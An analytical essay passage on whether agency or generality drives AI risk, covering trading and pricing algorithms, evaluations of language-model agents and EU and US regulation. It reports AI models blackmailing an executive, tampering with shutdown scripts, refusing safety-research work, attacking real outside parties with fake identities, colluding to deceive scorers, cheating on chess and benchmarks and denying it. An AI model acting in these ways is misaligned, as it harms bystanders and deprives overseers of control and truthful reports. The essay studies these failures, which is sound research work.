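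The reply is right about remedies, since a law against weapons research would not remove a machine's hidden goal. But the limit on a person's attention is also evidence against the claim that agency in the machine hardly matters. A capable agent would lift that limit by making the strategic decisions that an attacker would otherwise have to make.

The argument also does not show that specialists are as dangerous as general systems. Its most plausible route to lasting control involves an intelligence agency with a system that excels at hacking, manipulating people and analysing strategy. That system may lack goals, but it is broad. A paperclip machine alone would give its owner little power over an army. The most dangerous specialists are those with a single capability that can do enormous damage by itself, and pathogen design is the clearest candidate.

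Another reason to accept the argument used to be that AI systems might develop other capabilities well before they could plan, so a catastrophe directed by humans would come first. Language models have made this less likely for general systems, since the best can already carry out long projects. The reasoning still applies to biological tools, whose abilities can improve without any progress in planning.

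### Trading programs that acted too fast

Specialist systems that act can do harm even when nobody intends it. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. A joint report by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, traced the crash partly to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, for an investment firm. Futures are agreements to buy or sell at a set price on a later date, and these tracked the American stock market.

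The firm had set the program to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. In a calm market this rule spreads a large sale over many hours. That afternoon, high-frequency trading programs began passing the same contracts rapidly back and forth. Their trades increased the volume, so the selling program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. It finished in about 20 minutes, whereas an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

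The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Buyers returned, and prices soon began to recover. Some economists dispute how much of the crash the selling program caused, and prosecutors later charged a British trader with manipulating the same market. In each account, the programs followed narrow rules, and the harm came from how they responded to one another.

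Knight Capital, one of the largest American stockbrokers, had a simpler failure on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's order, a technician installed new trading software on only seven of the company's eight servers. When the market opened, incoming orders activated an old, unused function on the eighth. The function kept sending orders because it no longer tracked whether earlier ones had been filled.

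In about 45 minutes, Knight's system made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The company lost over $460 million and needed a rescue from investors within days. Staff made matters worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working, which activated the old function there too. Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

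In both failures, the programs did damage because they could place real orders, placed them much faster than anyone could check them, and affected many others in the market. They did not need to seek power, learn anything new or understand people, and none of them resisted being switched off. A five-second pause helped end the Flash Crash, and Knight's losses grew because its staff did not know what to stop. The obvious remedies are limits on how much a program can trade, automatic pauses and a switch that staff can find quickly.

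Markets can also absorb errors unusually well. Exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices during the Flash Crash, and investors could lend Knight money. A fault in software that controlled a power grid or a missile launch might leave no time for correction and no way to reverse the damage. That software need be no more intelligent or general than Knight's, so the severity of the accident would depend on the actions available to the software.

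### Pricing algorithms that learned to collude

Trading programs of this kind follow rules that people wrote. Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues studied algorithms that learn their own strategies in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In their simulations, two or more sellers repeatedly set prices for competing products. Each used Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning that keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation. After each round, the algorithm updates one entry:

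new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [profit + γ × best Q(s′, a′)]

Here s is the situation (the prices in the last round), a is the price the algorithm has just chosen, and s′ is the situation that follows. The last term is the highest value in the table for any price a′ in s′. The number α sets how quickly the algorithm learns, and γ sets how much weight future profit gets. The table contains nothing about customers, competition law or the other seller's software.

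Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the level that a monopoly would earn:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

In most of the experiments with two sellers, the sellers captured between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that joint monopoly pricing would give them over competition. For example, if competition would give a seller a profit of 10 and joint monopoly pricing 20, a seller earning 18 has captured 80%. The algorithms had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This made price cuts unprofitable. Nobody had told the algorithms to cooperate, and they had no way to exchange messages.

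The effect weakened as the algorithms gave future profits less weight, and it largely disappeared when they could not remember past prices. Similarly, in theory, a system that looks only one step ahead has no reason to keep its options open. For the pricing algorithms, a longer horizon led to high prices rather than self-preservation, because prices were all they could represent or change.

One criticism is that the algorithms needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, much longer than a real company could wait. Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for the effect in the German petrol market, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In areas with two or three competing stations, margins rose only when all of them appeared to have adopted it, as one would expect if the software weakened competition. But the researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations used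 the software, and they could not see how it worked.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer answered the objection about speed in another way. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), they had general language models set prices, and the models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how high the prices went. General models thus reached a similar outcome without the long training, so collusion did not require a narrow system.

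### Whether narrow agents are safe to operate

Bengio and colleagues are mainly concerned about agency, but they think people may be able to operate narrow agents safely. Specialisation limits intelligence, which is one of the three parts of agency in their scheme. On loss of control, the trading cases are consistent with this view, because the operators never had to outwit the programs, even though the programs caused serious accidents.

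They caution that several narrow agents might collude. The pricing experiments show that agents with very little understanding can reach a joint strategy that harms people outside the group, and that inspecting the agents' messages would not reveal it. The experiments also met most of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion, since a few similar sellers repeatedly made decisions that the others could see.

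Escaping human control would be much harder for a group of specialists than keeping prices high was for the pricing algorithms. The algorithms could coordinate because each could see the others' prices and all earned more from the same outcome. Specialists in hacking, finance and persuasion would need to combine their knowledge, and at least one would need to have a model of the people who might stop the group. An overseer of the kind Ngo feared could do both, but it would no longer be a specialist. Operators of narrow agents therefore have to examine how the agents are connected, as well as what each can do alone.

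## What tests and incidents show about general agents

Most evidence about general agents comes from language models with tools. These models combine agency with generality, so when one of them misbehaves it is hard to tell which property was responsible. Researchers could separate the two with controlled comparisons:

- They could give one model the same information twice, once with a question to answer and once with a task to carry out. Its knowledge stays the same, so a difference in behaviour would point to the effect of acting.
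- They could give one agentic task to models of different ability. Every model is then an agent, but some know more and can do more.
- They could give a narrow agent and a general agent the same goal and the same available actions.

In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared answering with acting, and also tested eight models of different ability on the same set of agentic tasks. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given a narrow agent and a general agent the same goal and the same available actions. The best-known experiments tested whether language models protect themselves or their goals at all, which is a more basic question.

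### Blackmail and shutdown

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave 16 language models a job handling email at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%.

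The researchers then varied the model's reasons to misbehave. In some versions, the prompt gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans. In others, the company planned to replace it, but their goals did not conflict. Some models misbehaved when only one of these reasons was present, but none resorted to blackmail when both were absent. This roughly matches what the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, since the models acted against people only when people threatened their goals or planned to replace them.

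In 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested whether AI models would resist being shut down. It gave the models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that a script would soon turn the computer off. OpenAI's o3 tampered with the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the prompt told the model to allow the shutdown, it tampered in 7.

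Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that o3 was confused about its instructions, because it could not both finish the problems and let the computer turn off. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, o3 stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that several newer models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered even after a clear instruction not to. The tampering still looks more like persistence at a task than self-preservation. The result is the same for the person trying to turn the system off, but a developer would need to know the cause to fix it.

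In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a goal such as making money might lead a model to copy itself, deceive its evaluators or avoid shutdown, and used another model to judge the responses. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason towards correct answers showed such behaviour more often than models trained mainly on human ratings. That fits the worry that rewarding results makes a system more goal-directed. But the two groups also differed in reasoning ability, and a written response to a scenario is weaker evidence than an action.

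### Contrived scenarios and borrowed goals

Many critics regard these experiments as contrived. The blackmail scenario left the model few other ways to achieve its goal, and it presented the affair and the replacement close together in a small set of emails. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might simply have continued the story. Lynch and colleagues acknowledged that the set-up was artificial and said they knew of no such case in real use.

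Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. One might expect the opposite if the model had merely been playing a part. However, the comparison can't establish that the model's beliefs caused the difference, because they were not assigned at random. Whatever made it suspicious may also have made it cautious.

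A related objection is that the prompt supplied the goal. This is a good argument against any claim that the models had lasting ambitions of their own. It matters less to someone deciding whether to deploy an agent, because customers also supply goals by prompt, and because the threat of replacement was enough to trigger the behavior in some models even when the company's plans didn't conflict with any goal they had been assigned.

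By the summer of 2026, agents had attacked real targets that nobody had planted for them. These incidents help answer the objection that test scenarios are artificial, which is harder to do with laboratory tests alone.

### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI was testing how well agents could hack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the misuse safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off.

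UK AISI ran the exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project by using fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who had no part in the exercise. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026). The maintainer did not accept the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted.

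The incident is harder to dismiss as contrived than the blackmail test, because nobody had written the maintainer into a story or given the model a reason to fear for itself. It still wasn't ordinary use, since UK AISI had asked the model to break into something and had removed the filters that might have stopped it. UK AISI said that its choices had enabled the behaviour to some degree.

The assignment was also bounded, since it ended when the agent found the data. Neither report describes an attempt to survive or to gather power for later. But a service in Drexler's sense has bounded resources as well as a bounded task, and an agent with open access to the internet hardly has bounded resources.

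Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests by another partner. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity of this kind, so four in 481 million is not a useful rate.

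*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the largest case, in which OpenAI agents escaped an offline test environment in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. Drexler had hoped that engineers could prevent collusion partly by controlling what each system knows and whom it can reach. Here that control failed, and the agents were all working for the same score.

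### One model as answerer and as agent

After the incident, the institute tested whether Mythos 5 had understood what it was doing. Agents on long tasks periodically replace the record of their work with a shorter summary. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then either questioned the model or let it continue the task with a simulator in place of the internet.

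With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But the clarifications made no difference to how often it attacked when it carried on with the task. Even with all 16, it continued in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, which usually worked, though it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

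Mythos 5 was the worst case, but six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The exception, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it also reasoned more about whether someone was testing it.

This is the closest available test of what agency adds, since the model has the same knowledge whether it answers or acts. But asking about harm draws attention to harm, which may explain some of the difference between the models' answers and their behaviour. In the runs where models attacked, they explicitly considered possible harm to real people only 11% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether a real person would be harmed, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

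Working on the task also seemed to distort the model's beliefs. The longer Mythos 5 worked, the more often it said that the maintainer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave. One was that the exercise must be solvable, so the only route the model had found must be the intended one. All 15 supported the conclusion that the target was fake, and that conclusion allowed the model to continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks regardless of how the model justified its methods. They could not check this because they had no access to Anthropic's training data.

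A developer who only questions a general model may learn little about how it will act, and the model's answers about its own conduct can be unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that UK AISI tested five models on cyber tasks and that, when asked, most would not admit they had cheated.

Generality contributed to the incident too. Mythos 5 could not have found its route without knowledge of how people write software together and respond to pressure. A program that could only probe the simulated network would have run out of options and stopped.

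### More capable models on the same task

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated exercises to see how often other models would attack an uninvolved party. Each model attempted every exercise two to five times.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Runs in which the model attempted the final stage of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
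| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |

The attack rate rose with ability among the OpenAI models. It also rose from Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5, but Anthropic's later models almost never attacked. Ability alone therefore does not predict the rate.

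The models' written reasoning helps to explain this. When GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 stopped short of an attack, they mostly cited practical obstacles. The other models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's score of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a more capable model with the same attitude might have got past the obstacles. Opus 4.8 might also have scored higher if it had not reached the limit on how much text it could handle in 153 of its 200 runs.

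The reason the later Anthropic models did better is less clear. They were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that the exercise was a test of their conduct, which Mythos 5 raised as a possibility in only 2% of runs. UK AISI therefore does not attribute the improvement to better training. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes this as a point on which UK AISI and Anthropic disagree. If the models behaved well only because they recognised a test, the low rates would not carry over to real work.

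GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, stated in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, which they were. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that its attacks still matter, because they were outside its instructions and because, in the real incident, Mythos 5 had wrongly declared its target to be simulated. They also cite OpenAI's finding that a model showed such beliefs in 0.76% of traffic from real use inside the company. A model's belief that nothing is at stake is therefore a weak reason to discount its attacks, since it may believe the same when the harm would be real.

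The models differ in training as well as ability, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of generality. It suggests that a more able agent can do more when it oversteps its limits, while its training strongly influences whether it tries to overstep them.

### Narrow and general agents at the same game

A chess experiment is the closest substitute for the missing comparison between narrow and general agents. Palisade Research had language models play Stockfish, a specialist chess program far stronger than they are, and told them to win. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 tampered with the game in 88% of its runs and never won fairly. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted to tamper in 36% of 123 runs.

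Both players were trying to win the same game, and only the general one cheated. But Stockfish considers only legal moves, so it could not have cheated, and it was winning, so it had no need to. The general agent had wider knowledge, more available actions and a weaker position, and we can't tell from the experiment which of these mattered most.

A fairer test would add "edit the board" to the moves that Stockfish considers and let it calculate the result. Because Stockfish searches for wins, it would presumably choose that move whenever it was losing. If so, it follows the rules only because it cannot represent or make illegal moves.

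Tests in small grid worlds suggest that an agent can learn to avoid shutdown without general knowledge. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a 2017 paper from DeepMind, presents a set of simple environments for testing reinforcement learning agents. In one of them, the agent may be interrupted on its way to a goal, but it can press a button that disables the interruption. The route with the highest expected reward includes pressing the button, so an agent that knows only the grid can learn to take it. The agent does not need to understand people or shutdown, because its designers have put the off-switch in the grid.

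Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, rewrote these environments as text so that language models could attempt them. Narrow and general agents can now be tested on versions of the same problems, but a reinforcement learning agent discovers the button by trial and error over many episodes, while a language model reads a description and may recognise a famous test. A difference in their scores would therefore reflect how they learned as well as how much they know.

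### Cheating rates among general agents

A less dramatic way agents misbehave is *reward hacking*, which means satisfying the measure of success without doing the job properly, for instance by tampering with the scorer. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, shows how often 20 models did this across 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

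According to Faisal's account of the results, cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

The highest rate is nearly eighty times the lowest, yet all these systems are general agents. Neither distinction can explain this difference, because each puts them all in the same category. Something else must explain it, and training is the most likely cause. Developers can evidently change the rate, since Anthropic's Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5.

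The exact ratio means little because the lowest rate depends on very few cases. Even Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is far too wide to be due to chance. Some of it may reflect ability, since a model that can do the job is less likely to fake it, and some models may be better at recognising tests. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself.

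Other comparisons show a similar spread. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks that offered tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check, and at least one model never took them. Results were worse on hacking exercises. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 1,518 attempts by 22 models and found that all but one of the models cheated under ordinary instructions. A stern warning lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more after a warning. An instruction is the easiest safeguard to add, but on this evidence an operator should test it on the particular model before relying on it.

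Cheating of this kind is far less serious than disempowering humanity. It is relevant to loss of control because an agent that cheats puts a measured result ahead of what its operators want, and many of the more alarming scenarios begin that way. We don't yet know how often cheating leads to something worse. Anthropic researchers reported in August 2026 that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, a spread that resembles emergent misalignment.

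### Tests in which nothing went wrong

Some attempts to provoke sabotage have failed. In October 2026, Google reported that its Gemini 4 Argon model did not undermine safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so. The model did occasionally try to game its grading during training. Evaluators also found no confirmed sabotage of safety research when four earlier models worked as coding assistants in an AI laboratory, although two of the models often refused to help with the research.

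These results count against any claim that a capable general agent will inevitably turn on its overseers. One would expect them if the model has no goal that sabotage would serve, or if training has made it unwilling to use sabotage. One would also expect them if the model had noticed that it was being tested.

A clean test record can't rule out rare failures. If an agent misbehaves with probability p in each independent run, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Opus 5.5 went 300 runs without an attack. An agent that attacked in 1% of runs would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, so Opus 5.5's true rate is probably below 1%, at least in exercises like those. But an agent that went wrong once in 1,000 tasks would pass the same test about three times out of four, and a company that gave it a million tasks a day could expect 1,000 failures daily. Tests of a few hundred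 runs can identify the worst models, but developers who want to find rarer failures have to monitor agents at work.

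## Where laws and proposals draw the line

Legislators have mostly based AI rules on generality rather than agency. The main AI laws in Europe and the United States select models by how broad they are, usually using a training-compute threshold. Developers of those models must then assess autonomy as one of the risks.

### Three lines in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, draws one line by how a system is used, regardless of how general the system is. It prohibits some uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as recruitment and border control. The European Commission, which enforces part of the Act, cites an early estimate that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

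The Act also distinguishes general-purpose models from other models. It defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

The third line sets apart general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes that a model has the capabilities required for this label if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A developer can argue that the label should not apply to its model, and the Commission can apply it to a general-purpose model below the threshold.

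"Significant generality" is too vague for a developer to check. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that misses these criteria can still be general-purpose, and some models above the compute threshold are not. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, and neither is one that only plays chess or models the weather.

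Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) describes the first formal amendments to the Act, which took effect on 27 July 2026. They postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. The 10²⁵ threshold stayed the same. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can now inspect them, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

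Of the five sample systems, the general-purpose rules cover the question-answering model and the computer-using agent, and cover them equally if both run on the same model. They do not cover a translation service that runs on its own specialised model, or the trading algorithm. Trading is not on the list of high-risk uses either.

### Why compute stands in for generality

Laws use training computation, or "compute", because developers can estimate it easily, even before training ends. A common approximation is:

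training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with one billion parameters reaches 10²³ FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Counting tasks is much harder, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues found with their translation example. The Commission concluded that nobody could list all the tasks a general model must perform. It chose compute, which it called "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

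The compute threshold is imperfect partly because a specialist system can also use a great deal of compute. The Commission deals with this through the language requirement and the exceptions, but applying the exceptions requires a judgement about how broad a system is, which the threshold was supposed to replace.

Developers also find ways to reach the same performance with less compute. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) cites a study in which the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, an ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP (10²⁶ / 2.5³) in 2026. A developer could then reproduce it without crossing the European threshold. The Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when such improvements make it necessary.

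Training compute also leaves out the computation a model does after training. In programming contests, repeated attempts with feedback raised a model's score considerably without changing the model. Developers can also stay under a compute threshold by distilling a large model into a smaller one. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model at a cost above $5 million.

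Aguirre, a physicist who supports limits on compute, calls compute "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk". For specialist systems, the link between capability and risk is the weaker of the two, because a small model with one dangerous skill may pose more risk than a large model without it.

### A separate line for biology

A law that relies on generality can leave out a specialist model that may be dangerous. One example is the protein-design model ESM3, which completes partial descriptions of a protein's sequence, structure or function. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, although it calls these judgements subjective. It reports that ESM3 was trained with 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about ten times the Commission's figure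 for general-purpose models. But it concludes that the EU AI Act does not appear to regulate ESM3 in any meaningful way, because the model does not generate human language.

Legislators probably did not intend this. Annex XIII of the Act, which lists the grounds for labelling a model a systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output, but the Commission can apply that label only to general-purpose models. It could decide that ESM3 is general because it performs many different tasks with proteins, but the Commission's examples of models that are not general-purpose, such as one for physical systems, suggest otherwise.

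President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required US developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. This allowed the government to learn about a powerful specialist biological model without first deciding whether it was general. Developers had to submit reports and safety test results but did not need permission under the order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

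Even this threshold would have missed some tools. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ to ESM3's smallest version, which anyone can download, but the figure fits the largest version much better. By the approximation above, a model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 771 billion tokens needs only about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. With the largest version's 98 billion parameters, the same calculation gives about 5 × 10²³. If these estimates are right, the American order would have covered the version that its developer keeps behind safety filters but missed the one that people can run on their own computers. Assessing biological tools one by one, as RAND did, would avoid this error, though someone would have to keep the assessments up to date.

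### Whether specialists face stricter rules

In March 2025 El-Mhamdi and colleagues objected that the AI Act restricts some specialised models more than models presented as having general capabilities. They blamed this on lobbying by the companies that build large models, and compared it to giving a general practitioner more freedom than an ophthalmologist to operate on a patient's eye. Under the Act, for example, a program built only to rank job applicants has to meet the high-risk requirements, while a chatbot that could rank them on request may not have to.

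The EU AI Act's strict requirements depend on how a system is used, so they can also apply to a general system. Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* describes draft Commission guidance that would apply the high-risk rules to multi-purpose systems, such as agentic platforms, unless their documentation, marketing and contracts consistently exclude high-risk uses. The Act also makes a company responsible as a provider if it repurposes a general system for a high-risk use.

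This answers the objection on paper, but enforcement may be uneven. Thousands of customers may use a chatbot for recruitment even if its maker's contract forbids it, and an inspector will find a dedicated recruitment program much more easily than these uses. For now, the imbalance is partly reversed, because the Commission can already fine developers of general models, but the high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027.

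### American state laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law combines generality with a compute threshold ten times the European one. It places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk.

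California's SB 53 uses generality to decide which models it covers and agency to decide some of the questions developers must answer about them. Its general definition of an AI model notes only that autonomy varies, but autonomy plays a larger role in its definition of catastrophic risk. The dangers listed there include a model evading the control of its developer or user, and a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Either counts if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

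New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also applies to large developers of frontier models and will require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, is the first state law to require that such developers undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

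Congress had three major proposals before it in early December 2026. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closer to regulating agency, because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A liability rule like this applies after harm occurs, so nobody has to decide in advance which models are agents.

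An older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, included autonomy in its definition of "artificial superintelligence." Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025. Under its definition, such a system can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and can potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. The definition also covers AI that people could easily modify to meet it. But the bill used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which developers had to submit their systems for evaluation.

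### Why agency is hard to write into law

The European Commission notes that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that people use the term inconsistently. It considers a separate category unnecessary because the rules for systems and models already apply to agents. Autonomy can still affect whether a model is designated a systemic risk, because Recital 111 lists the model's "level of autonomy and scalability, or the tools it has access to" among the factors.

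A developer takes on most duties when it releases a model, but a customer can add scaffolding to it the next day. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal provider only if the change uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times the training compute that Qureshi and colleagues report for ESM3. Adding a scaffold uses no training compute, and the fine-tuning on 6,000 examples that made GPT-4o misaligned would fall far below the threshold.

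The customer who builds an agent still becomes the provider of a new AI system, and must meet the high-risk requirements if the agent's purpose is on the list of high-risk uses. General office work would usually not be on that list.

Legislators could define agents by the tools a model has at release, but developers could then avoid the rule by selling the model and the tools separately. Legislators could instead count as an agent any model that customers can easily turn into one. By late 2026 this would include nearly every capable general model, so the rule would cover roughly the same models as one based on generality.

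A more promising approach is to regulate whoever connects a system to the world, as European financial law has done for years. MiFID II, its main directive on markets, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which an algorithm decides such things as the timing, price or quantity of orders "with limited or no human intervention". Firms that use it must set trading limits and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. These rules cover the trading algorithm even though it is not on the AI Act's lists. The definition works because a trading program can take only a few kinds of action and regulators can name them all, but nobody could write a similar list for an agent with a web browser.

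### Aguirre's triple intersection

Aguirre would use both distinctions. He argues that the most acute risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, a combination currently unique to humans. He would count how many of the three a system has to a strong degree:

- **None:** no requirements.
- **One:** no requirements for training. Requirements for deployment depend on the risk and the use.
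- **Two:** the developer registers before training. Before deployment, it needs independent audits and an approved "safety case", a documented argument that the risk of major harm is low enough.
- **Three:** the government approves a safety plan before training. Deployment requires much stronger guarantees, including an off-switch that nobody can remove.
- **Any model above 10²⁷ FLOP in training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use:** prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit.

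While governments set up this system, he would make developers strictly liable for harm from AI systems with all three properties, meaning they would pay even if they were not at fault. Developers could avoid strict liability by showing that their AI is weak, narrow or passive.

His scheme separates most of the sample systems sensibly. He gives trading bots as an example of strong autonomy and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as an example of strong intelligence without generality. The genome-design model would probably be classed with AlphaFold, as having one strong property. That classification suits the risk of losing control but reflects little of the risk of misuse, so safeguards against someone designing a pathogen would depend entirely on how regulators judged "risk and use".

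The question-answering model is harder to place. Aguirre counts autonomy as strong if a system can perform many-step tasks without much supervision or "can easily be made to" do so, and a passive system must remain passive "even under modest modification". In early 2025 he could reasonably list GPT-4 as lacking autonomy. Its successors can finish tasks that take a person about a week once someone runs them in a loop, so they would now have all three properties even when sold without tools. This wording keeps a model from counting as passive just because it comes without scaffolding, but it leaves very few highly capable general models in the passive category.

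Generality is also hard to apply as a criterion. Aguirre lists MuZero as strongly general, but his definition requires a model to perform tasks it was not specifically trained for. MuZero's learning method is general, but each trained network plays only one game, so a regulator would have to decide whether to classify the method or the network.

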